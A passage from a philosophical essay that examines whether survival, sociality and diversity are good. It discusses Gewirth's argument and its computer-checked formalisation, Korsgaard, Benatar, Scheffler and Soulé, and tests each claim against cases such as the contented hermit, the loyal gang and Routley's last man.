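Hou and Green also think it absurd to undercut "the existence of value itself". Whether extinction would do this depends on whether value needs valuers. If value does not need them, it could outlast humanity, and a planet of thriving animals might still be good. If it does, a lifeless universe would contain nothing good or bad. Most people alive today would still judge such a universe a terrible loss by their own standards, but someone with different standards could disagree without being inconsistent.

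Another problem is the premise that only humans make moral evaluations. If aliens or conscious AI systems could make them too, human extinction would not end valuing, and the argument would support only the survival of valuers of some kind. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives a broader version: talk of values is as good as meaningless without conscious creatures. This version does not require humans to be the only valuers, so it gives no special support to human survival.

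Hou and Green call their ethic "clearly anthropocentric" and suggest extending it to other species. Each species would have its own foundational values, typically survival and reproduction, plus society if the species is social. The reductio does not extend in the same way. Beetles do not make moral evaluations, so the extinction of a beetle species does not end moral evaluation. The argument shows only that beetles must survive and reproduce to continue existing.

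Even a successful reductio would rule out seeking extinction but not being indifferent to humanity's future, so it would not prove that survival is good.

Diversity is not among the five values, and it would be hard to add by this method, because uniformity may make a population more fragile but does not guarantee extinction. The division of labour requires people with different skills, so the argument for society supports some variety of occupation, but not variety of species, cultures or opinions.

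### Gewirth's argument from action

Alan Gewirth, who taught at the University of Chicago, started from something harder to avoid than an opinion about humanity's future. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that anyone who acts at all is committed to respecting the rights of others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the reasoning, which each agent is supposed to go through in the first person:

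1. I act for a purpose.
2. I regard my purpose as good.
3. I cannot achieve purposes in general without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which means that I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So all agents with purposes have a right to freedom and well-being.

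"Good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards a burglary as good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through unforced and informed choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health, food and shelter, which a mountain climber and a tomato grower both need even though they need different equipment. The second level consists of the conditions for keeping one's abilities undiminished, such as not being a victim of theft or broken promises. The third consists of the conditions for expanding those abilities, such as education and self-esteem.

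Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect their own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people their actions affect. Gewirth argued that an agent who denies the principle contradicts something they accept whenever they act.

Gewirth thought this avoided Hume's objection because his argument starts from a value judgment that each agent has to make from its own point of view, "my purpose is good", rather than inferring a right to freedom from the fact that agents need it. This limits what he could prove. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument shows at most that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights. Gewirth thought this was enough because, in his view, what a rational agent ought to do is what it is justified in thinking it ought to do. A sceptic could reply that a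 belief may be unavoidable for every agent and still be false.

### From needing something to having a right to it

The move from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "others ought not to interfere" is the most disputed part of the argument. A chess player may need her queen to win, but she does not conclude that her opponent has a duty not to capture it. A soldier under fire can want very much to live and still believe that the enemy soldiers do nothing wrong by shooting back.

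Gewirth argues that an agent who does not claim a right to freedom and well-being thereby accepts that others may take them away, and that no agent can accept losing what they must have. But "accept" could mean two things here. A soldier in battle does not accept being shot, in the sense that he will do all he can to prevent it, but he does accept that the enemy violates no duty by shooting him. Gewirth has to show that an agent who resists a loss in this way cannot also accept that others violate no duty by causing it, and the soldier seems to do both.

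Alasdair MacIntyre objected that rights, unlike needs, depend on socially established rules. He compared claiming a right in a society without such rules to presenting a cheque where money does not exist.

### From my right to everyone's

Gewirth's last step uses a principle of consistency: if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give you one too. The principle is sound, but its implications depend on what "right" meant in the earlier step.

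Gewirth's argument works only if "I have a right to my freedom" means that other people have a duty to leave me alone. Consistency then gives me the same duty towards them, which is a moral conclusion. But Gewirth had not justified this meaning, because the fact that I need my freedom does not show that anyone else has such a duty. The claim could instead mean only that I have reason, given my goals, to oppose interference. Consistency then requires me to grant that you have reason to oppose interference with your freedom, but an egoist can agree to this and interfere anyway, just as a soldier can agree that the enemy has every reason to fire.

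In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the computer scientist Kornai quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who thought that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find out where. Kornai took the argument more seriously and called for someone to turn it into a formal proof.

### The computer-checked version

*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2018) formalises Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. A standard laptop can verify the formal proof in under a second.

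Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined two logics. The first is a logic of obligation, developed by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which handles conditional duties such as "if you have broken a promise, you ought to apologise". The second is David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. In Kaplan's logic, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used this kind of guaranteed truth to represent what every agent must accept from its own standpoint. In the table, "necessarily good" means good in this guaranteed sense.

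| Axiom in plain words | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Whoever acts for a purpose regards it as good | Gewirth |
| Whoever regards a purpose as good also regards what they need for it as good | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| It is possible to have freedom and well-being, and possible to lack them | Added, because in this logic nothing impossible or unavoidable can be obligatory |
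| Whoever is an agent is one from every standpoint | Added |
| Anything possible ought to be so, given that it is necessarily good for someone | Added |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added, though close to Gewirth's own words |
| Someone interferes with a thing exactly when that thing is not possible | Added |

They defined a right as an obligation on others not to interfere. Their proof starts from the premise that I need freedom and well-being for everything. These are therefore necessarily good for me, so I ought to have them. It ought then to be possible for me to have them, which means that nobody ought to interfere. By their definition, I therefore have a right to both.

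The 2018 version proved only that each agent has this right from its own standpoint. The April 2019 version added a stronger theorem, that all agents have it from every standpoint. This required no new moral axiom, because the existing ones already applied to everyone.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, describe the gaps they repaired as minor, but the one filled by the axiom that turns "necessarily good for someone" into "ought to be so" is not. That axiom is the step from needing something to having a right to it, which critics had been disputing for decades. Nothing in the logic ties this "ought" to the standpoint of the agent who benefits. An egoist who thinks that his own freedom is good and that other people's freedom is no concern of his would reject the axiom. The axiom about interference,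 taken literally, also has the odd implication that somebody has interfered if an avalanche makes a climber's well-being impossible.

The axiom also implies that contradictory things ought to be so. In Carmo and Jones's logic, a conditional obligation can hold only if some possible situation meets its condition. The condition here, "this is necessarily good for someone", does not vary between situations, so if it holds in one, it holds in all of them. The axiom therefore makes everything possible good for everyone, and it follows that anything that could be either true or false ought to be true, including both a person's freedom and its absence. Isabelle reports no error because this logic allows conflicting obligations. The proof, in the file *Theory GewirthArgument*, begins by assuming that the agent acts for a purpose, but the steps that establish the right never use that assumption.

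This mistake in the translation can be fixed by making the axiom an ordinary conditional: if something is necessarily good for an agent, and might or might not be the case, then it ought to be the case. Gewirth's conclusion still follows, now from the fact that the agent acts, and the absurd obligations no longer follow. The egoist's objection applies equally to both axioms.

A computer check establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program called Nitpick to find a small imaginary world in which all the axioms hold, which shows that they are consistent. But consistent axioms can be false, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) reports a similar project on Kant. The author used Nitpick to show that Kant's universal law does not follow from the logic of obligation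 alone, and so added it as an axiom.

### Kornai's claim about artificial agents

Kornai wanted a formal proof because he wanted a guarantee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level abilities in all areas. Mathematicians have proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so no AGI will ever do it, however clever it is. Kornai hoped that Gewirth's principle would constrain AGI in the same way. The argument for the principle is about agents that have purposes and can reason, not humans specifically.

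After the formalisation, *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) concluded that if we accept Gewirth's argument, the principle binds any human or AGI. In a later talk, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) said that a system becomes bound as soon as it admits that it can reason and set its own goals. He added that developers generally train current language models not to admit this.

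Kornai is right that if the argument works for humans, it works for any machine that acts for purposes and reasons about them. But the proof covers such machines only if its axioms are true of them, and an AI could reject the disputed axiom for the same reasons as a human egoist. The comparison with geometry is also misleading because squaring the circle is impossible, whereas violating Gewirth's principle only makes an agent inconsistent. Even an AI that accepted the proof might not act on it.

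Another difficulty, which Kornai himself raised, is that a machine might accept the principle but deny that humans are agents, much as people have treated goldfish as automata whose well-being does not matter. The formal proof cannot resolve this, because it assumes, as one of its added axioms, that whoever counts as an agent from their own standpoint also counts as one from everybody else's.

### Korsgaard and the shmagent

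The constitutivist Christine Korsgaard also argues from what people must accept in order to act. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that people's reasons for acting come from how they see themselves, for example as a parent, a nurse or a friend. A person can question any one of these identities, but someone with none would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard used "humanity" to mean our nature as reflective creatures who need reasons to act. She concluded that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity.

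Korsgaard's argument improves on Hou and Green's because it concerns what a person needs in order to value things now, not whether valuing will continue later. It still has to show that valuing my own humanity commits me to valuing yours. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, meaning that if my humanity gives me a reason, that reason can have force for you too. An egoist would dispute this, as he disputes Gewirth's last step.

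In later work Korsgaard argued that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent. Someone who gives in to whichever urge is strongest is not fully in charge of what they do, and acting on principle puts them in charge. She compared this to building a house: just as a house that lets in the rain is bad, whatever its builder wanted, an action that fails to unify the agent is defective as an action.

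In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagined someone who replies that they do not care about being an agent. They are happy to be a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but does not aim to unify itself. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess. If agency is like chess, its rules bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and the rules cannot supply that reason.

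Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity, including chess, is also an exercise of agency. Second, a person can step outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent, including the shmagent who argues with Korsgaard, is weighing reasons and is therefore already an agent.

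Ferrero's reply shows that nobody can *argue* against agency from the outside, but it does not show that the standards of agency deserve respect. Enoch answers that even if I could not stop playing chess, I might still have no reason to try to win. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends Korsgaard's side differently, by arguing that agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems possible, since a man may have had no good reason to become a father and still have duties to his child. But constitutivists would then have to explain why agency gives rise to reasons, as fatherhood does, when chess does not.

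Ferrero accepts that agents can deliberately stop being agents, even by suicide, and for survival this concession matters more than the outcome of this dispute. Someone deciding whether to die weighs reasons and meets the standards of agency until the end. So agency may be inescapable in Ferrero's sense without giving every agent a reason to stay alive. He also leaves open whether anyone can derive substantive norms from agency, and some critics think agency is too thin a basis for them.

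### How much of the three claims such arguments could support

If Gewirth's argument worked, it would give every agent a right to life. Others would have to refrain from killing them, and to help them survive when this required no comparable sacrifice. The right would cover anyone who can be expected to act for purposes in the future, including infants, but not viruses and probably not permanently unconscious patients. The argument gives life only instrumental value, as something agents need to pursue their purposes.

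The right can usually be outweighed. Gewirth ranked rights by how much agents need what they protect, and allowed the use of force against attackers. But he thought some rights are absolute. In one of his examples, terrorists threaten to use nuclear weapons against a city unless a lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought Abrams must refuse, even though thousands of people could die, because the terrorists would be responsible for what they chose to do.

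Gewirth's argument does not show that humanity should continue. If everyone freely decided to have no children, the species would die out without anyone violating a right to freedom or well-being. Hou and Green's argument would rule that decision out, but it has little bearing on any particular person's life. Supporters of "survival is good" cannot simply combine the two arguments, because they concern the survival of different things.

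Even the right to life might mean little for machines. Kornai and colleagues point out that the sanctity of life makes little sense in a community whose members could be rebooted with little or no loss. If an AI could pursue its purposes through a backup copy, it might not need to keep any particular copy running.

The case for sociality is stronger in that Gewirth's principle requires agents to take one another's interests into account. He argued that it also justifies laws, courts and a welfare state. But it does not require anyone to enjoy company or live in a group, so a hermit who harms nobody and helps injured hikers complies with it fully. Hou and Green argue for living in society, but only because humans would die out in isolation, so their argument does not apply to an agent that can survive alone.

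Gewirth's argument gives diversity the least support. The right to freedom protects people who want to live differently from their neighbours, but it does not make variety itself good. If everyone freely gave up mountain climbing to grow tomatoes, the world would be less varied, but nobody would have violated Gewirth's principle.

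## Testing survival, sociality and diversity against cases

Moore's belief that nobody needs to derive the most basic moral truths is part of a view called intuitionism. On this view, someone who understands such a truth and thinks it over can see that it is true, much as they can see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. If the three claims are truths of this kind, it doesn't matter that nobody has derived them.

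Bedke (2026), in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, traces the view to British philosophers such as Samuel Clarke, who wrote in 1706 that every moral duty follows from three self-evident ones: piety towards God, equity and love towards other people, and self-preservation. The last two closely resemble "sociality is good" and "survival is good", but none of the three resembles "diversity is good".

Some self-evident truths are not obvious. Most people need a moment to see, for example, that one man can be both the father and the grandfather of the same child. A truth can also be obvious without being self-evident, as in Sarah McGrath's example that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Almost every adult finds this obvious, but someone who had never heard that smoking is harmful could fully understand the sentence and have no reason to believe it. "Survival is good" may likewise seem obvious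 only because people know what human lives usually contain.

Besides Moore's imagined universes, intuitionists use cases from ordinary life. In 1930, W. D. Ross thought that people first notice in particular situations that having made a promise counts in favour of keeping it, and come to see the general principle from these cases. He called the moral convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics" and compared them to scientists' observations. Derek Parfit thought that people recognise moral truths by thinking, as they do in mathematics. Michael Huemer avoids the term "self-evident", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics*. He argues instead that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it until you find a reason to doubt it. Moral appearances can mislead, just as two lines of equal length can look unequal.

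### What a counterexample can refute

One exception refutes an absolute claim such as "always preserve life", but a pro tanto claim is harder to refute. Suppose I have promised to help a friend move house, and on the way I see a child drowning. I should break the promise and save the child. This does not show that promises count for nothing, and I still owe my friend an explanation. Ross held that a duty can be real even when a weightier one overrides it.

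To test a pro tanto claim, we need two cases that differ only in the feature in question. If survival is pro tanto good, adding survival and changing nothing else should make things better. A single pair in which it makes no difference, or makes things worse, is enough to show that survival is not good in every case. The defender then has to restrict the claim. Jonathan Dancy thinks this will happen to every moral principle, because the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of doing something, but the pleasure a torturer takes in torture makes the torture worse.

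People's judgments about cases can change with the wording of the question. In a 1996 experiment that Bedke describes, Petrinovich and O'Neill asked people whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. On average, participants slightly disagreed with diverting the trolley when the question mentioned the one person's death, and slightly agreed when it mentioned the five people saved. Such shifts are a serious problem for anyone who relies on quick verdicts about what to do. They are less serious for Ross, who thought people could see which considerations matter but not how much weight each has.

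Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, proposed a stricter test. An apparently self-evident claim deserves full confidence only if it is clear and precise, still seems true after careful reflection, is consistent with other such claims, and is not denied by experts. "Survival is good" is too vague to meet the first condition. A more precise version might meet it, but would still fail the last because some philosophers would deny it.

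### Survival with nothing else added

Survival is good for a hospital patient with a broken leg who will go home and live an ordinary life. But for a patient who will die within a month, in pain that no drug relieves, living out that month may be worse than death, so survival cannot be good overall in every case.

A defender can reply that survival is still worth something to the patient in pain, but that the pain outweighs it. We can test this by removing the pain without adding anything pleasant. Suppose doctors can put the patient into a dreamless sleep that lasts until death, which comes after either a week or twenty years. If survival is good for its own sake, the patient is much better off with the twenty years. But to many people, including you or me if we were the patient, the extra years would seem to make no difference.

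Some religious believers disagree. They hold that human life is sacred in any condition, and they would say that the longer sleep preserves something valuable. But if each year of dreamless sleep has some value, then, surprisingly, enough years of it could be worth more than one last afternoon awake with one's family. A believer can deny that the years ever add up to so much, but then bare survival has so little value that it could only decide between options that were otherwise equally good.

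Destroying a pathogenic bacterium seems to matter very little if it is sealed in a vial and can never harm anyone or be of any use. Killing a person under anaesthetic is a terrible wrong, even though neither is conscious at the time. The obvious difference is that the person would have woken up and gone on to live a life they cared about.

Only a qualified version of the claim is consistent with these cases: continued life is pro tanto good for someone if it contains, or could come to contain, things worth having. Most people would accept this, but it makes the value of survival depend on what a life contains, so it is close to the claim that more of a good thing is good.

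### Benatar's argument against creating people

The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), he restates the argument, which compares a world where a person exists with one where that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
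| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar's argument depends on the difference between the two entries on the right. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing has an advantage when it comes to pain, existing has no advantage when it comes to pleasure, and so never existing is better.

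Benatar imagines two people, Sick and Healthy, to explain how something good can fail to be an advantage. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick but doesn't make Sick better off than Healthy. Critics answer that quick recovery is useful only to people who get ill, whereas pleasure is more than a remedy for pain.

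Benatar does not expect readers to accept the asymmetry just because it sounds right. He argues that it best explains four other judgments:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having one because it would suffer.
- We can regret creating a suffering child for the child's sake, but we cannot regret, for anyone's sake, failing to create a happy one.
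- We are sad about suffering in distant places, but not about the happy people missing from uninhabited islands.

One difficulty is identifying whom the absence of pain is good for. According to Elizabeth Harman, quoted on the philosophy blog For the Love of Wisdom, Benatar means that it is good for the person who would have existed. He explains that it is better for that person's interests than the pain would have been. But by the same standard, the absence of pleasure is worse than the pleasure would have been. Benatar denies this, and his main reason for treating pain and pleasure differently is the four judgments.

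Those judgments have other explanations. Rivka Weinberg suggests that we have duties only to people who do or will exist. If parents create a miserable child, that child has a complaint against them, but if they don't create a happy child, nobody does. Benatar objects that Weinberg looks only at what happens when people violate these duties. Parents who fulfil the duty not to create a miserable child benefit no existing person, whereas parents who created a happy child would benefit that child. A natural reply for Weinberg's supporters is that wronging someone requires a victim, so it makes sense to look at violations.

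The judgment about uninhabited islands can also count against Benatar. People are neither sad that Mars has no happy people nor glad that nobody is suffering there. If the absence of pain were good in itself, they would have reason to be glad.

*The Goodness of Existence*, in Philosophy Now, raises the most persuasive objection: Benatar's argument implies that a life with no pain except one pinprick on the thumb is worse than never existing. Thaddeus Metz argues that the size of the pains and pleasures must matter. Benatar replies that it cannot, because on his view pleasures never count as an advantage, however large they are. His reply is consistent, but most people are surer that a wonderful life with one pinprick is worth starting than of anything in the table. Benatar is surer of the asymmetry, which he considers a fundamental moral truth, so appeals to intuition are unlikely to settle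 the dispute.

Benatar thinks that people who already exist can have a strong interest in continuing to live, so his argument does not imply that they should die. It is therefore compatible with the restricted claim about a person's survival. But it conflicts with the claim that humanity should survive, since that requires creating new people.

### Why humanity should continue

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that the main difference if humanity avoids extinction is that other people will survive them, and asks why this matters.

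Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because killing the last one per cent would also destroy humanity's future. Surveys suggest that the public is less sure, and some philosophers disagree. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes philosophers who see a further loss in extinction, as Parfit did, from those who hold an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad.

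Elizabeth Finneron-Burns assesses extinction using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. In her summary, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Extinction* (2023), she considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two. People who are never born cannot reject a principle, so she would have little objection if everyone painlessly and happily chose to have no children.

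Johann Frick also denies that the loss of possible people makes extinction wrong. He argues instead that humanity has final value, like a great work of art, a natural wonder or a culture, and that valuing such a thing properly includes wanting it to last. Someone who doesn't mind whether a cathedral burns down tomorrow does not really treasure it. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, and accepts that humanity's value would not justify its continuing if future lives were very bad.

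Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, uses a series of imagined futures to test Frick's view that humanity's existence has value of its own. In one, people keep being born forever, but every life is miserable, and extinction seems better. In another, every life is just barely worth living, and continuing seems better. Between these is a future in which every life is just barely *not* worth living, followed by futures in which the lives are improved slightly, one at a time, until all are worth living. If Frick is right, then at some point in the series humanity ought to continue even though the bad in future lives, taken together, would still outweigh the good, because the value of humanity's existence would make up the difference. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks Frick could avoid it only by placing arbitrary limits on when humanity's value counts.

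A limit need not be arbitrary. A painting's value depends on its condition, and nobody is obliged to preserve one that has rotted beyond recognition. But Frick would still have to say how well humanity must be doing before its survival has value. He could also accept Fanciullo's result, since people make sacrifices for things they value, and firefighters risk their lives to save cathedrals. But firefighters volunteer, while the people with lives not worth living would suffer for humanity's survival without having agreed to it.

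In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), Samuel Scheffler starts from what already matters to people. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. As the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* recounts, he asks how you would feel if you knew that a meteor would destroy all human life thirty days after you died of natural causes. In another version, nobody dies early, but everyone becomes infertile. Scheffler predicts that people would feel "profound dismay" and lose interest in many of their projects. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take fifty years to help anyone. People generally go on with such projects even though they know they will die, which suggests that in one respect humanity's survival matters more to them than their own.

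Harry Frankfurt doubted that the effect would be so broad, since people would still want comfort, music and friendship for their own sake. Even if Scheffler's prediction is correct, it is a prediction about human psychology. In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he drew four kinds of reasons from attachments like these:

- **Interest:** many of our activities are worth more if humanity continues.
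- **Love:** many people love humanity and do not want it to end.
- **Valuation:** extinction would destroy other things we value, such as singing, jokes and kindness.
- **Reciprocity:** future people depend on us, and the value of our lives depends on them.

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford who reviewed the book, objects that much of this describes what we care about without showing that we should. Someone who asks "why worry about future generations?" can just as well ask "why love humanity?" This matters for a universal claim because an agent that loves nothing human would have none of the reasons that depend on attachment. Scheffler also thinks some reasons do not depend on attachment, but these, like Frick's, require humanity to be valuable in itself.

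Handfield goes further, arguing that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but Handfield expects that in time they will favour ending it. The strongest claim most of these philosophers could share is therefore that it is pro tanto good for humanity to continue as long as people's lives go well, though Benatar would reject even that.

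### The hermit and the solitary mind

A contented hermit seems to be a counterexample to Aristotle's claim that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if they had every other good thing. Suppose a woman lives alone in the mountains, grows her own food, reads, watches birds and is never lonely. If her life is going well, company is not necessary for a good life.

This leaves open whether her life would be better with a friend in it. A defender of sociality might say she is content only because she doesn't know what she is missing. Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both, so let us suppose she once had close friends and a happy marriage, remembers them fondly, and still prefers solitude. If what is good for people depends on what they want when they are well informed, company would not make her life better. The defender can still insist that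 friendship is good for her whatever she wants, as some philosophers think knowledge is. But then it is hard to see what would count as evidence against the claim.

Real hermits also tend to rely on other people. Christopher Knight lived alone in the Maine woods for 27 years by stealing food and supplies from nearby cabins. Our imaginary hermit learned to speak and read from other people, and somebody else made her books. So company may have been useful to her even if she no longer needs it.

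We can test whether sociality is good for every agent by imagining a mind that has always existed alone on a distant planet. It spends its time on mathematics, maintains itself without help, cannot feel lonely and would take no pleasure in company. If a second mind of the same kind appeared beside it, and the two ignored each other and carried on with their mathematics, the company would not seem to have improved anything. So mere company is not good for every agent.

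Affection is a better candidate for final value. A man might die after forty happy years of marriage to a wife who loved him, or to one who despised him but pretended so well that he never suspected it. His experiences are exactly the same in both cases, yet most people would much rather have the first life. If they are right, being loved is worth something beyond the pleasure and security it brings. Moore similarly judged personal love to be one of the greatest goods.

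It could be true for everyone, including the solitary mind, that love between creatures capable of it is good for its own sake, without every agent having a reason to look for love. The solitary mind would then be right to conclude that something good happens on Earth, but it would not itself be missing anything it could have. So companionship may have final value and still be good only *for* beings like us. One reason for caution is that everyone who has judged the marriage case belongs to a social species, and we don't know what a solitary mind would say about it.

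### The loyal gang

Sociality can also serve bad ends. Suppose a gang robs elderly people. Its members trust each other, share the money fairly and never talk to the police. Their loyalty makes them better at robbery, so the world would probably be better if they fell out. This refutes the claim that sociality is good overall in every case.

We can test whether the loyalty has any value of its own by comparing this gang with one whose members cheat and despise each other but do the same amount of harm. Whether the loyal gang is better in any way depends on which part of their loyalty we look at. Most people would see some good in a member sitting up all night with another who is ill. But when a member refuses to reveal where the victims' money is, out of loyalty to the rest, the loyalty seems to count for nothing, or even to make matters worse. Kant similarly said that self-control makes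 a scoundrel both more dangerous and more repulsive.

A defender can say that loyalty is always pro tanto good and that the harm to the victims outweighs it. That explains why the member should talk, but not why his silence seems to have no merit at all. A simpler answer is to separate the members' affection for each other from their cooperation in crime. If they gave up robbery, repaid their victims and remained friends, hardly anyone would object to their affection.

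These cases narrow "sociality is good" to the claim that affection between beings who can care about one another is pro tanto good for its own sake. Living in groups and cooperating are valuable only when they lead to something else worthwhile.

### Soulé's postulate and the value of nature's variety

In *What is Conservation Biology?* (1985), an article that helped found the field, the biologist Michael Soulé listed "Diversity of organisms is good" among the value judgments on which he thought conservation rests. He wrote that people can accept or reject such a statement but cannot test or prove it. He did think it might be "as close to a universal norm as we can come", since humans in general enjoy variety. As a sign of this, he mentioned that American zoos had over 100 million visitors a year and national parks over 200 million.

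At most, these figures show that people widely accept the claim. They also suggest that variety is good because people enjoy it, which would give it only instrumental value. But Soulé's most fundamental postulate was that the variety of life has value whatever its usefulness to humans.

Soulé acknowledged the gap between facts and values. Even if losing species turned land into desert, he wrote, it would not follow logically that this was bad. He did not consider natural extinction bad, because new species eventually replace the old ones. Nor did he think conservation was about the welfare of individual animals. A biologist who sees a wounded rabbit knows that evolution could not proceed without such suffering and that rescuing the rabbit does nothing for its species. Someone who thinks the rabbit's pain matters more than the variety of rabbits will not find Soulé's norm self-evident.

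Soulé took part of his approach from Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who introduced the term "deep ecology" in 1973. Naess thought that the richness and diversity of life are valuable in themselves, and that humans may reduce them only to satisfy vital needs. He extended this to human cultures and ways of life, but excluded differences that exist because one group exploits another. This sensible exclusion means that he did not treat every kind of variety as good. In his personal philosophy, he derived the norm of diversity from a more basic one, "Self-realisation", because he thought a greater variety of life gives more scope for it.

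The best-known case for such views is the last man, which the philosopher Richard Routley described in 1973. The last human alive, knowing that nobody will come after him, destroys every animal and plant he can. We can suppose he does so painlessly. No human will ever be worse off because of this, but most people think he acts wrongly. Routley concluded that human interests cannot be all that matters.

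One response is that we are judging the man's character, which is no evidence about the value of what he destroys. But if lightning burned down the last forest instead, many people would still feel that something valuable had gone. The forest contains life, beauty and perhaps animals with feelings, as well as variety. We can test diversity separately by supposing that the last man will cut down exactly ten trees, either ten oaks from a forest of millions or the last ten trees of a rare species that is no more beautiful than the oaks and supports no other life. If cutting down the rare trees seems worse, variety itself may have some value. The intuition is weaker here than in Routley's case, though I suspect most conservationists would share it.

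The comparison of futures in *Open-ended ethics of phenomena* has the same flaw when used as a test. Its diverse universe also contains minds as conscious as ours, and people may prefer it to the dead universe because of those minds alone. The paper concedes that readers would want to know whether the inhabitants live in well-being or in torture.

Donald Maier, in his 2012 book *What's So Good About Biodiversity?*, argued that most defences of biodiversity make a mistake of this sort. Bees are valuable because they pollinate crops, and a forest may be valuable because it stores carbon or because people love it. None of this shows that *variety* is valuable, just as the value of each book in a library does not show that it is good for the books to differ. Maier examined the usual arguments, including those from medicine, ecosystem services and ecological stability, and concluded that they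 all fail.

Diversity is also hard to measure. Soulé noticed that Sydney, Athens and Cape Town each have many kinds of garden plants, often more than grew there before the city was built, but the same roses and bougainvilleas grow in all three, so each place has become more diverse while the world has become less so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) describes a study of South Africa's Cape region, where the west had more species but the east had more evolutionary diversity. Carlos Santana uses findings like this to argue that conservationists should drop the concept of biodiversity and ask directly which living things are valuable. He adds that some species have negative value, and that many people would rather see Ebola gone.

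### A million lives, and a thousand diseases

In one case, a million happy people each live on a separate planet, unaware of the others, and their lives are identical down to the last thought. In another, a million people are just as happy, but their lives are all different. One is a fisherman, another a composer, and another a grandmother with forty grandchildren. Many people would say the varied world is better.

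The varied collection of lives is not better for anyone in it than the uniform one, because everyone is equally happy in both. Someone who thinks that only well-being matters should therefore be indifferent between them. They might say we prefer variety because we imagine travelling from planet to planet and getting bored, although nobody travels in the story. One could defend the preference with Moore's view that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. A varied collection of lives could then be better than a uniform one even though no single life in it is better.

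If variety has final value, it should be worth giving up at least a little happiness for it. Suppose we could turn the identical lives into varied ones by making ten thousand people slightly less happy. They could reasonably ask why they should lose out for a pattern that nobody will ever see. Some people will then no longer prefer the varied world, which suggests that variety mattered to them only as a tie-breaker.

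Variety among bad things is a harder test of "diversity is good". Ecologists often measure diversity with the Shannon index, which adds up −*p* ln *p* for every kind, where *p* is the share of individuals that belong to it. The index is zero when there is only one kind, and rises as there are more kinds in more equal numbers. Suppose a thousand people in one town have the same illness, while a thousand people in another are split equally among ten illnesses. The index for illnesses is 0 in the first town and ln 10, or about 2.3, in the second. If everyone suffers equally, the second town is no better for its diversity. It may well be worse off, because its doctors need ten treatments instead of one.

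The same holds for cruelty. A regime that tortures a thousand prisoners in a thousand different ways is no better than one that tortures them all in the same way, and its inventiveness makes it seem more horrible. The cases in each pair differ only in variety, and the variety adds nothing good. So not every kind of diversity is pro tanto good, and if Soulé's postulate covers disease-causing organisms, it needs an exception for them.

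The remaining claim is that a varied collection of things that are already good is sometimes better than a uniform one. It is the least secure of the three restricted claims because it rests mostly on the case of the million lives, and people who care only about well-being can reject it without making an obvious mistake.

### Three values on one island

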